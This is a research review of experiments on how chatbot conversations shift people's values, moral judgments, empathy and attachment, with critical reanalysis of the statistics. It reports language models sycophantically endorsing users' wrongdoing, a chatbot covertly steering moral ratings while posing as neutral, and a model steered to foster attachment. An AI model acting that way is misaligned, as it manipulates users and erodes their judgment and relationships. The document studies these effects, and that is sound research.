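Psychologists tried to shift people's values for decades before they tried it with AI. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 such experiments, most of them with university students. Very few measured participants' values again weeks later.

Some experiments changed people's values with very light methods. In one, people with both Western and Chinese cultural backgrounds looked at ten pictures. Western pictures moved them towards the personal half of Schwartz's circle (*d* = 0.40), and Chinese pictures moved them towards the social half (*d* = 0.43). In another, scenes from the film *Into the Wild* made universalism more important to viewers (*d* = 0.40). Maio and colleagues used social pressure by showing participants an invented ranking of their peers' values and asking them to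 explain why those peers might care so much about the top value. The target values became more important to participants, and the opposite values became less important.

The most useful comparison for AI is a 30-minute exercise by Arieli and colleagues. Participants read evidence that caring about others brings benefits, checked off kind things they had done, wrote about one of them, and then wrote an essay to persuade a panel that benevolence matters. Self-transcendence values rose (*d* = 0.53), and in an experiment with a four-week follow-up, the effect was still present (*d* = 0.43). The first figure probably includes a demand effect, because participants who had just written an essay in favor of benevolence could guess what result the experimenters wanted. A demand effect is a weaker explanation for the result after four weeks, though participants might still have remembered what the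 study was about.

Brief exercises can shift people's reported values by around 0.4 or 0.5 standard deviations. But these exercises generally pushed values in a chosen direction, which ordinary chatbot conversations usually aren't meant to do.

### A chatbot that named no values

Rahman and colleagues tested whether a chatbot would shift people's priorities even when it wasn't meant to. In each of three rounds, their 200 participants read a real dilemma from Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in a set of portraits. Each dilemma set someone's own interests against obligations to other people. The dilemmas included the better-paid job in another city and a teenager who hoped to become a personal trainer while his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. Another was about a 23-year-old who had signed a tenancy two hours away from his family, who relied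 on his rent money and his care for a younger sibling.

AI appeared only in the second round. Three groups of 50 people talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The prompt cast the model as a "thinking partner" and told it not to argue for any value, recommend anything or settle the question. The remaining 50 people read a fixed text in which AI restated the considerations already in the dilemma. The team told participants the study was about giving advice and assessing AI, so they had little reason to show a change in values to please anyone.

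The main outcome was a personal-focus score, calculated from the centred ratings:

personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) ÷ 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) ÷ 10

The multipliers are the number of portraits in each group. A score of zero means a person gives both halves of the circle equal weight. All four groups of participants began slightly on the social side. After the conversation, ChatGPT users had moved 0.43 points further towards personal focus than the control group (*d* = 0.51), Claude users 0.38 points (*d* = 0.46) and Gemini users 0.31 points (*d* = 0.37). All three differences were significant, and the models did not differ detectably from one another.

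In the last round, with a new dilemma and no AI, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08 points. The chatbot users' own scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points but did not return to their starting level. The rest of the gap closed because the control group's score rose by 0.11 points. Perhaps giving advice on dilemmas like these moves people towards personal focus anyway, and the chatbot only made the change happen sooner. The whole session typically lasted 29 minutes, so the "temporary" difference faded within one sitting.

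Most of the shift was in self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. It rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the control group. Centred scores for self-transcendence, or concern for others, fell, but this was largely a side effect of centring, because the raw scores dropped by only 0.01 to 0.20 points.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models passed on the individualistic leanings of Western societies, which earlier audits had found in chatbots' answers. A simpler possibility is that spending more time on the task changed people's answers. The chatbot groups spent about 12 to 14 minutes on the second round, compared with nine in the control group, and people who think longer about a stranger's problem may conclude that the stranger should put himself first. A group that made notes alone for as long as the chatbot groups worked would help to separate these explanations.

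Participants' opinions of the chatbot did not significantly predict how far their priorities shifted. After the conversation, they rated the model on seven measures, including likeability, intelligence and moral trust. Together the ratings accounted for 7.5% of the variation in how far priorities shifted (p = 0.131). In a group of 150, seven unrelated predictors would account for about 4.7% on average by chance (7 ÷ 149). The study was too small to rule out a modest link, and the researchers did not vary how likeable the models were. Still, the result suggests that asking users whether they trust a chatbot is a poor way for a company to find out whose priorities it has shifted.

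The conversations affected the advice participants wrote, which shared more words and ideas with their own chatbot's messages than with the same model's messages to someone else about the same dilemma. But how much a person borrowed did not explain how much their values changed, and the advice did not become more alike across participants.

### A chatbot told to change moral judgments

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested deliberate persuasion. Fifty-three young adults at the University of Hong Kong rated eight misdeeds from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance. In another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class.

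Participants rated each of the eight misdeeds before and after a conversation. For four of the misdeeds, they spent five minutes discussing the misdeed with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their rating. For the other four, they chatted about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight misdeeds again.

If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot tried to lower it by bringing up mitigating circumstances, such as pressure on the wrongdoer. If it was below 5, the chatbot tried to raise it by pointing to foreseeable harm. For a rating of exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. The prompt described the chatbot as an empathetic coach with a neutral position and included an instruction never to reveal which way it was pushing.

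| Average rating of immorality | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The stricter row has fewer people because many participants did not give a low rating to any of the four misdeeds they discussed. Taken at face value, the table shows persuasion in both directions that lasted two weeks.

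### Why high ratings fall by themselves

The trouble is that the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and ratings tend to move that way without any help. What someone answers on a given day is partly a settled view and partly chance, such as a bad mood or a hasty reading. An unusually high answer is more likely to have had chance pushing it up than down, so the next one will probably be lower. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. For ratings that vary by about the same amount on both occasions:

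expected next rating = average + *r* × (first rating − average)

Here *r* is the correlation between ratings on the two occasions. If the average is 5.5 and *r* is 0.7, ratings that start at 7.5 will average 5.5 + 0.7 × 2.0 = 6.9 on the second occasion, and ratings that start at 3.2 will average 5.5 − 0.7 × 2.3 = 3.9, even without any conversation about them. On those assumptions, regression to the mean alone would produce nearly all of the two-week fall in the table and about half of the two-week rise.

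The combined average of the neutral chats cannot show this regression towards the middle, because it mixes high ratings that drift down with low ones that drift up. The study's overall "persuasion index" has the same weakness. For the persuaded ratings, it counted any movement in the chatbot's chosen direction as positive, and that direction was nearly always towards the middle. For the neutral ratings, it counted rises as positive and falls as negative, so regression largely cancelled out.

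To address this danger, Teng and colleagues also split the neutral ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below it. Straight after the conversations, the persuaded ratings had moved significantly more than the matching neutral ones for the stricter view (p = 0.008) and, narrowly, for the lenient one (p = 0.045). The neutral ratings had not changed significantly. This is good evidence that five minutes of argument immediately changed people's judgments.

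Their evidence for a lasting change is weaker. They compared ratings given straight after the conversation with ratings given two weeks later. Neutral ratings that had begun above 5 fell during this time (p = 0.005), while the persuaded ones did not fall significantly further. They took this to mean that the persuasion had lasted. But the neutral ratings may have drifted down to the level the persuaded ones had already reached, in which case the conversation no longer made any difference. They do not report the comparison needed to rule that out, which is between the change from first rating to last in persuaded and neutral ratings that began on the same side of 5.

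The stricter judgments look more durable, since they rose by about 1.5 points and regression to the mean would have to be very strong to explain the whole rise. But neutral ratings that began below 5 also rose slightly over the two weeks, and the difference between the persuaded and neutral ratings in that period was not significant (p = 0.12) in an analysis of only about 20 people.

### Effect sizes that do not add up

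The paper's effect sizes need correcting as well. For the persuasion index straight after the conversations, it gives a *d* of 0.181 beside a *t* of 3.51 from 51 people. When the same people experience both conditions, the *t* value leads directly to one common version of *d*:

*d* = *t* ÷ √*n* = 3.51 ÷ √51 ≈ 0.49

The overall difference was therefore well above the printed figure, although regression to the mean inflates this index by an unknown amount.

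Teng and colleagues also say that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, with *d* rising from 1.58 to 2.27 for stricter judgments and from 0.74 to 1.04 for lenient ones. These numbers appear to be the standard deviations of the changes, and the paper's p-values fit this reading. To get *d*, the average change should be divided by these standard deviations. Among the 26 people pushed in both directions, this gives about 0.79 and then 0.65 for strictness, and 0.54 and then 0.51 for leniency. For leniency in the full group of 47, it gives 0.61 and then 0.64. So the effect held roughly steady or shrank slightly, while the changes in people's answers varied more.

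Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, and the chatbot influenced these ratings much less than it influenced their moral judgements. The overall effect was modest at first (p = 0.026) and no longer significant two weeks later (p = 0.624). People who had come to think a manager's favouritism was less wrong did not reliably want a lighter punishment for the manager. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and the team concluded from this that they were unaware of the influence. Asking them directly whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds would have been a better test.

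### Letting chance choose the direction

Comparing two randomly assigned groups avoids the problem of regression to the mean, which affects both groups alike and so cannot create a difference between them. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, randomly assigned people to one of two chatbots. One argued from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and the other from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results.

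In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed every dilemma with their chatbot and judged it again, and two weeks after that they judged them all once more without it. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would bring about a greater good, so the two principles conflict. In the other ten, a similar act brings too little benefit to be worth it, and both principles count against it. If *A* is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the benefit is small, and *B* the share they reject when it is large, the method gives two scores:

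utilitarian leaning = *A* − *B*

deontological leaning = *B* ÷ (1 − utilitarian leaning)

Someone who rejects 90% of the harms that do little good and 50% of those that do a lot of good has a utilitarian leaning of 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4, and a deontological leaning of 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. A person can therefore score high on both.

The two groups began with almost the same leanings. Immediately after the discussions, people who had talked to the deontological chatbot leaned more towards deontology than the other group (*d* = 0.90), and those who had talked to the utilitarian one leaned more towards utilitarianism (*d* = 0.98). Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. About a fifth of the original 160 participants had dropped out by then, but this is still much better evidence of lasting influence than the Hong Kong study.

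However, participants had discussed the same dilemmas they later judged again, so some may have remembered a verdict, or an argument for it, without changing how they would approach a new case. In a second study, 274 Americans gave their views, straight after the dilemmas, on 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had never mentioned, including assisted dying, compulsory organ donation and gun restrictions. Lyu and colleagues found that the deontological chatbot made people lean more towards deontology, and that this shift was associated with less willingness to vote for all 11 policies. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect on policy views.

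The policy result comes from a mediation analysis, which multiplies the chatbot's effect on moral leaning by the strength of the link between moral leaning and policy views. Participants were randomly assigned to chatbots but not to moral leanings, so religion or politics could account for part of that link. They also answered the policy questions in the same session, so it is unclear whether the effect on policy views would last.

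### Why one shift faded and the others lasted

| | Rahman and colleagues | Teng and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues (first study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the chatbot | None given | Towards a stricter or more lenient view | Towards one of two moral principles |
| What could change | Weight given to broad values | Verdicts on particular misdeeds | Leaning towards rules or results |
| Questions at the last measurement | New portraits after a new dilemma | The same misdeeds | The same dilemmas |
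| Time since the conversation | Minutes | Two weeks | Two weeks |
| Difference at the end | Almost none | Present, but partly regression | Smaller than at first, but clear |

These results are compatible. A chatbot that argues for a conclusion gives people reasons they can recall two weeks later, whereas a thinking partner mostly draws more attention to some considerations, and that attention can fade as soon as the subject changes.

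The studies also tried to change different things. In the terms of Schwartz's theory, Teng and colleagues changed judgments about individual cases, although they call these "moral values". Someone can decide that the manager was under pressure, lower the rating from 8 to 6, and still value fairness exactly as much as before. The studies measured change differently, too. People who face the same question again can repeat their earlier answer, whereas participants who had to advise a new stranger and rate new portraits had no earlier answer to repeat.

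The exercise by Arieli and colleagues suggests that it matters a great deal whether influence is directed toward a particular value. The exercise was meant to promote benevolence, and participants still valued it more four weeks later, so lasting change is possible even in a broad value rather than a verdict. A chatbot that argued for benevolence might have the same effect, but the participants wrote much of the argument themselves, which may be why the effect lasted. An ordinary chatbot's undirected influence seems more fleeting, though even a few minutes of it could matter if millions of people were making decisions during that time.

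### Whether warmth itself moves values

None of these trials isolated the effect of emotional attunement. Teng and colleagues told both their persuasive and neutral chatbots to be empathetic, so warmth could not explain the difference between them. The other two teams did not vary warmth either. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied a chatbot's warmth and then measured its users' personal values.

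Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing whether conversations with emotionally attuned AI change people's values, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In trials with 3,534 people, they varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its users. They measured the model's appeal, users' attachment and wellbeing, and beliefs about whether AI is conscious, but not what people held important in life. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophantic chatbots made people less willing to repair a conflict. That finding is relevant, but agreeing with someone is not the same as being warm to them.

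The best reason to expect warmth to matter comes from research that did not involve AI. In *Attachment Theory and Concern for Others' Welfare*, Mikulincer, Gillath and colleagues (2003) asked Israeli students to recall people who had supported them or to look at a picture of supportive people. Other students thought about something pleasant but unrelated to support, or about something neutral. Those reminded of support gave more importance to benevolence and universalism, and their mood did not explain the difference. This fits the hope that emotionally attuned AI could lead people to care more about others, but the researchers measured values immediately afterwards and used reminders of support from people, not from software.

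The evidence so far is mixed. Reminders of support led students to value the welfare of others more, while conversations with general chatbots led adults to value their own success more. A warm chatbot might do either, depending on whether its users come away feeling secure or thinking mainly about themselves. Kirk and colleagues have shown that researchers can vary a chatbot's warmth among thousands of people for a month. Repeating that trial with the PVQ-RR at the start, at the end and some weeks later would show which way values move. The new trial should use enough portraits to score benevolence and universalism separately.

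## Testing whether people treat others better or worse

People can rate benevolence higher on a questionnaire without helping anyone, so testing the hopeful claim also requires measuring whether they help others. The best evidence that researchers can prompt such behavior comes from studies of compassion meditation, which did not involve AI.

### What two weeks of compassion training changed

In *Compassion Training Alters Altruism and Neural Responses to Suffering* (2013), Weng, Fox and colleagues randomly assigned adults who had never meditated to one of two courses, each using recorded instructions for 30 minutes a day over two weeks. One group practised feeling compassion for a loved one, themselves, a stranger and someone they found difficult. The other practised reappraisal, which means reinterpreting stressful events in their own lives to make them less upsetting.

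Afterwards, participants played what they took to be an unrelated online game with real people. They watched a "dictator" who had $10 give only $1 to a victim who had nothing. Each participant had $5 and could spend any part of it to make the dictator hand over twice that amount. If the participant paid *X* dollars, the others ended up with:

victim = 1 + 2*X*

dictator = 9 − 2*X*

A payment of $2 would leave them with $5 each. The compassion group paid $1.14 on average, which brought the victim to $3.28, and the reappraisal group paid $0.62, which brought the victim to $2.24 (*d* = 0.65). Participants kept whatever they didn't spend, and nobody told them to use their training.

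The sample was small. Of the 56 people who finished, Weng and colleagues excluded 15 who suspected that the other players weren't real, which could have made the two groups less alike. They didn't measure generosity before the training, although the compassion group also paid more than a separate sample of untrained people. Some participants may have wanted to punish the dictator more than to help the victim.

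In *Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game*, Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer (2011) measured helping before and after training. Players steered a character through a maze towards a treasure and could open gates for another player on the way. Helping rose among 27 people trained in compassion but not among 32 trained in memory techniques (p = 0.05 for the difference). The rise within the compassion group was significant only on a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility of a fall. According to *The impact of mindfulness meditation on social and moral behavior* (2022), trainees who practised more helped more when the other player could not return the favour.

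Even a phone app might make people treat others better. *Mindfulness and Compassion* (2015) compared 27 people who used the meditation app Headspace for three weeks with 29 who used a brain-training app. Afterwards, ten of the meditators (37%) and four of the others (14%) gave up their seat to an actor who seemed to be suffering. The difference would not have been statistically significant if one fewer meditator had done so.

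### How far to trust the meditation trials

*The limited prosocial effects of meditation* (Kreplin, Farias and Brazil, 2018) reviewed 22 randomised trials and rated none of them methodologically strong. In the 16 trials with enough data to combine, meditation increased compassion and empathy but had no clear effect on aggression, prejudice or feelings of connection. Some of these trials may provide little evidence about kindness to other people, because a trial could be included if it measured only self-compassion.

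The review is best known for concluding that compassion rose only when the control group did nothing, and only when one of a study's authors had taught the meditation. Its figures don't fully support this. The average correlation between meditation and compassion was 0.37 in trials with an active control group and 0.36 in trials with a passive one, so the effect was just as large with an active control group, though less certain. The correlation differed more by teacher, at 0.42 when an author taught and 0.26 when an outsider or a recording did. That difference is a fair reason for suspicion, though it could be due to chance.

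*Spreading positive change* (2023) describes a longer programme, lasting up to nine months, in which Böckler and colleagues found that compassion practice also increased altruistic behaviour. But *A Literature Review to Identify Effective Web- and App-Based mHealth Interventions* (2023) summarises an online trial by Galante and colleagues in which people who practised loving-kindness meditation did not help significantly more than people who did light exercise.

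Compassion practice probably makes people somewhat more generous, at least for a while. This is weaker evidence that loving chatbots would do the same, because the trainees practised caring about other people, while someone who talks to a loving chatbot mostly receives care. Much of what a comforting chatbot does is closer to reappraisal, which also aims to relieve one's own distress, and the reappraisal group was less generous than the compassion group.

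### One exchange with an approving chatbot

The clearest evidence that a conversation with AI can make people treat others worse is *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They first tested 11 language models, which affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

The 49% seems to be a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase. On general requests for advice, human replies affirmed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was about 48 points higher. Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. The human rate was zero because the researchers chose posts with that verdict, so a relative increase can't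 be calculated for this set. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of problematic actions that included deceiving people and forging a signature. GPT-4o was among the models tested, and newer ones may behave differently.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested the effects of such approval. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a Reddit quarrel and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Some participants received replies that endorsed their actions, and others received disapproving ones. The table gives the effect of approval in points on seven-point scales.

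| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, stated source also varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
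| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Compared with disapproving replies, approving replies made people feel 62%, 43% and 25% more in the right, and made them 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to make amends. All of these differences were significant. The live chat, which is closest to ordinary use, had the smallest effects (25% and 10%). Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 50% apologised or admitted fault after approval, compared with 75% after disapproval.

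When participants believed that a reply came from a person, they trusted it more and rated it more highly, but it changed their judgement of the quarrel no more than the same reply with an AI label. People may therefore feel less heard by an AI and still accept its view that they are in the right.

### Approval compared with criticism

Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies with disapproving ones, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from approval. A critical reply may itself make someone more willing to apologise. The team had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval.

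Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a more neutral chatbot by having a second model remove any validating language. In an experiment with 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict once with a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or become worse at taking that person's perspective, than those who used the neutral one. People can refuse to apologise without blaming anyone more, so this result does not contradict Cheng and colleagues' study, but approval on its own may do less damage than their comparison suggests.

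A sycophantic chatbot may also do less obvious harm. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 592 people named someone they would normally go to for advice, then discussed a personal situation with one of the two chatbots. Those who talked to the sycophantic one expected to need more effort to make this person understand them (*d* = 0.18) and were more inclined to feel that they had already talked about the matter enough (*d* = 0.26). Both effects are small, but someone who stops talking about a quarrel too early may never hear a friend's view of it.

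Cheng and colleagues measured participants' willingness to make amends but did not check whether they later did. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault. Lower willingness is not always a worse result, because someone whose partner has treated them badly may be right not to apologise. This is less of a problem in the imagined quarrels, because the forum had already judged the person to be in the wrong.

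### When machines seem more human and people less so

An AI might also affect how people treat others even if it gives no advice. Kim and McGill (2024) argue in *AI-induced dehumanization* that when a machine seems to have feelings, people come to see other humans as slightly less human.

They base this on a well-known effect called assimilation. When people think of an example that seems to belong to a category, their judgement of the whole category moves towards the example. If the example is too extreme to belong, their judgement moves away from it, which is called contrast. In an earlier experiment that Kim and McGill cite, people rated themselves as more athletic after comparing themselves with the racing driver Niki Lauda and less athletic after comparing themselves with Michael Jordan. An AI that appears to have emotions seems close enough to a person to count as an example of one.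 But people still think it has less of a mind than a human, so it lowers their judgement of humans.

In one experiment, 280 people read about either AI that understands and responds to emotions or AI that often misreads emotions and only simulates empathy. They then rated AI and an average person on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully mature human). Those who read about emotionally capable AI rated AI higher than the other group did (41 versus 27) and rated people lower (78 versus 83). Next, everyone read about dehumanising working conditions at Amazon and chose a gift card to receive if they won a draw. Of those who had read about emotionally capable AI, 65% chose Amazon's card, compared with 52% of the others. Kim and McGill took this to mean that the first group cared less about the workers.

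Participants may also have chosen Amazon over Costco because an admiring article about AI made a technology company more attractive. A further experiment with 331 people avoids this problem. Participants read about a virtual assistant for customer service and could then donate a 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for the human staff. When the description stressed the assistant's sensitivity to emotion, 37% donated, compared with 50% when it stressed the assistant's ability to summarise customers' details. However, the second description also mentioned handing the customer over to a human operator, and this reminder of the human staff could have encouraged donations.

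The proposed mechanism, that seeing AI as more human leads people to see other people as less human, also explains little of the behaviour. On the analysis's statistical scale, the article changed gift card choices by 0.51, but this mechanism accounted for only 0.04. In the donation experiment, the figures were 0.54 and 0.03. Something else probably caused most of the difference.

Better support comes from the conditions in which the effect disappears or reverses. In an experiment with 651 people, a virtual therapist that responded to subtle emotions led participants to see other people as less human, but an AI that made complex medical diagnoses, showing intelligence without apparent feeling, did not. In another experiment, 451 people watched a robot either dance, which made it seem to have more of a mind, or do parkour. The dancing robot made people seem less human, but when participants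 also read that it had X-ray and infrared vision, it made people seem *more* human, as the contrast account predicts.

These experiments used videos and short descriptions, and no participant talked with an emotional AI. Using an AI companion for months might strengthen the effect, or users might get used to the difference between the companion and a person. Kim and McGill suggest that companies stress how machines differ from people and remind customers when they are about to speak to a human, but they have not tested whether such reminders work.

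### Coaching people to comfort others

AI designed to help people respond to someone in distress has improved their responses. In *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested a system called HAILEY with 300 volunteers from TalkLife, an online peer-support platform. Each volunteer answered ten real posts from people seeking help. HAILEY offered half of the volunteers suggestions as they wrote, such as replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!"

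Replies written with HAILEY averaged 1.77 on an automatic measure of empathy from 0 to 6, 19.6% higher than the 1.48 average for replies written without it. Other TalkLife users preferred the assisted replies 47% of the time and the unassisted ones 37% of the time. Among volunteers who said they had found the task hard, the average empathy score was 38.9% higher with help, at 1.74 compared with 1.25. But they said so after finishing, so the help may have influenced who reported difficulty.

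HAILEY made the volunteers' replies more empathetic, but it may not have made the volunteers themselves more empathetic. Most of those who consulted it inserted its suggestions directly into their replies, and the researchers did not test how they wrote after they stopped having access to it.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, came closer to testing that. They had 968 people comfort a language model that played someone in trouble, for instance after losing a job or a parent. Between conversations, an AI coach suggested improvements to some participants, such as asking more questions and giving less unwanted advice. These participants then wrote the next conversation without the coach's help. Their scores for expressed empathy rose by 0.98 standard deviations more than the control group's. Two short videos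 by a human expert produced a rise of 0.55, and the videos and the coach together produced 1.26.

The same model, GPT-4o, played the person in distress, coached the participants and scored them, so participants may partly have learned what GPT-4o scores highly. To check this, Kumar and colleagues asked 150 people to compare pairs of conversations, and they mostly preferred the higher-scoring one. The paper estimates that an observer would favour a coached conversation about two-thirds of the time, but its fitted curve gives about 58% for an improvement of that size. The experiment took about 20 minutes, and the researchers did not check whether participants were any better at comforting a friend a week later.

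People who described themselves as more empathetic were no better at expressing empathy, which casts some doubt on the hopeful claim. Their self-ratings explained at most 0.4% of the variation in scores. If that holds outside the laboratory, a chatbot could make someone feel more loving without making them any better at comforting a grieving colleague. Coaching helped because it taught people what to write. They did not have to feel loved or give anything up for anyone.

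### Warmth and approval as separate causes

Cheng and colleagues' experiment on tone is the best available test of whether warmth or approval causes the harm. Its 804 participants each read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Approval strongly affected how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends. Warmth had no significant effect on either, and it did not significantly change the effect of approval.

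With that many people, an effect of warmth close to the size of the effect of approval would have been obvious, but the study could have missed a smaller one. It also tested only one friendly message about an imaginary quarrel, which is much less than a loving companion offers, so it cannot show what happens once a user has become attached.

Ibrahim and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the instructions about tone the same and varying only approval. After talking about a personal situation, 391 people rated how much support they received. The approving chatbot scored higher than the neutral one on understanding and care (*d* = 0.54) and on recognition of their strengths (*d* = 0.73), but not on useful information. People evidently experience agreement as a form of care, so a user who calls a chatbot warm and understanding may be describing how often it agrees.

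Obvious flattery can make people trust a chatbot less. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot. It either adopted their opinion or kept to a balanced view, and its manner was either complimentary or neutral. Agreement lowered trust when the manner was complimentary and raised it when neutral. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that approval raised trust in the adviser's integrity less when the adviser's style was warm. A chatbot that always agrees may therefore be more persuasive if it is plain-spoken than if it gushes.

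Warmth and approval are harder to separate in real products because training a model to be warm can also make it more sycophantic, according to earlier work cited by Ibrahim and colleagues. But a reply can accept a feeling without endorsing what the person did about it. If a user shouted at their sister for arriving late, "You were exhausted, and waiting made it worse" accepts the feeling, while "You were right to shout" approves the act. Cheng and colleagues tested the second kind of reply and found that it was also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A warm chatbot could still ask how the sister felt.

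## Measuring the effects of weeks of use

Cheng and colleagues' participants read one message or had one conversation, but people who grow fond of a chatbot may talk to it for months. Over that time, the pleasure can fade while the urge to return stays. Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two normally rise and fall together, but a person can come to crave a drug they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues designed their month-long trial to test whether warm AI has a milder version of this effect on ordinary people.

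### Setting warmth like a dose

Kirk and colleagues needed versions of one model that differed, as far as possible, only in how much their replies encouraged the user to befriend them. They altered the behaviour of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations while it runs.

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every word, or part of a word, as several thousand numbers called activations. One can picture these numbers as a point in space, where moving the point in a certain direction makes the replies more formal, say, or more affectionate. The researchers looked for the direction that corresponds to relationship-seeking and pushed the activations along it:

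new activations = old activations + λ × *v*

Here *v* is the steering vector and λ (lambda) sets the dose. Suppose a model had only three activations, 0.2, −1.0 and 0.5, and the vector was 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2. With λ at 0.5, the activations become 0.4, −0.95 and 0.4. With λ at 0 the model behaves as usual, and a negative λ pushes it towards cold formality.

To find the vector *v*, the team had three language models write pairs of replies. In one reply, the model sought a bond with the user by joking, claiming feelings, disclosing something about itself or showing an investment in the user. In the other, it kept its distance. The team then trained *v* on about 15,900 such examples, using much the same loss that Maiya and colleagues used to create a loving character, but kept the model's own parameters fixed. Each training step randomly added or subtracted the vector. The team trained it so that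 adding it made the bonding reply more probable and subtracting it made the distant reply more probable, so a single vector works in both directions. The team trained 32 vectors and kept one, at layer 31, that strongly changed the model's warmth without making its replies less coherent.

Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can persuade a model to abandon them. When simulated users asked models to change their manner halfway through a conversation, models following a written persona shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while a strongly steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. The 297 people who judged the steered model found it steadily more sociable as λ rose.

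However, the vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. The warmer versions therefore probably agreed with people more, and some of their effects may come from approval rather than warmth.

### Twenty conversations in four weeks

The trial began with a census-matched sample of 2,028 British adults, the same people whose emotional use of AI appears in AISI's figures. They talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks in spring 2025 and earned £12 an hour. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 1,820 reached the final session.

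Each participant was randomly assigned a dose (λ of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), a subject (their own emotional and personal concerns or debates about British policy), and a model that either could or could not remember previous conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people from the same pool received the same kinds of random assignment but had only one session, followed by a survey a month later.

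Most of the results compare the two warm versions (λ above 0) with the two cold ones (λ below 0). They leave out the unmodified model, because users could change its manner just by asking. A gap between warm and cold might therefore mean that warmth attracted people, that coldness put them off, or both.

| Measure, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Warm minus cold | Course over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
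| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | Gap stayed about the same |
| Feeling connected to and understood by it | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | Settled by the end of the first week |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for starting level |
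| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.0 | Measured only at the end |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 | Measured only at the end |

Participants noticed when the AI had memory, but memory did not make it more engaging, more helpful or better for their health. Even among participants whose AI had no memory, those with a warm AI felt that it remembered more about them (+13.2 points).

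### Liking fell while attachment grew

Engagement fell by 0.17 points per session with the warm versions and rose by 0.19 with the cold ones, which narrowed the gap between them by about 7 points from the first session to the twentieth (0.36 × 19). Developers usually train models on preferences that people express after one short exchange, when warmth has its greatest advantage, so they will tend to overestimate how much users will enjoy warmth a month later.

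The evidence that wanting increased is less solid. Kirk and colleagues measured wanting each Friday by asking people how strongly they agreed that they were sad the week's conversations were over. Agreement rose by an average of 1.92 points a week. It rose faster at higher doses, by an extra 0.61 points a week for each unit of λ (p = 0.045). The average warm and cold versions differed by 1.5 units of λ, so agreement rose about 0.9 points a week faster with the warm versions, which adds up to less than 3 points between the first Friday and the last.

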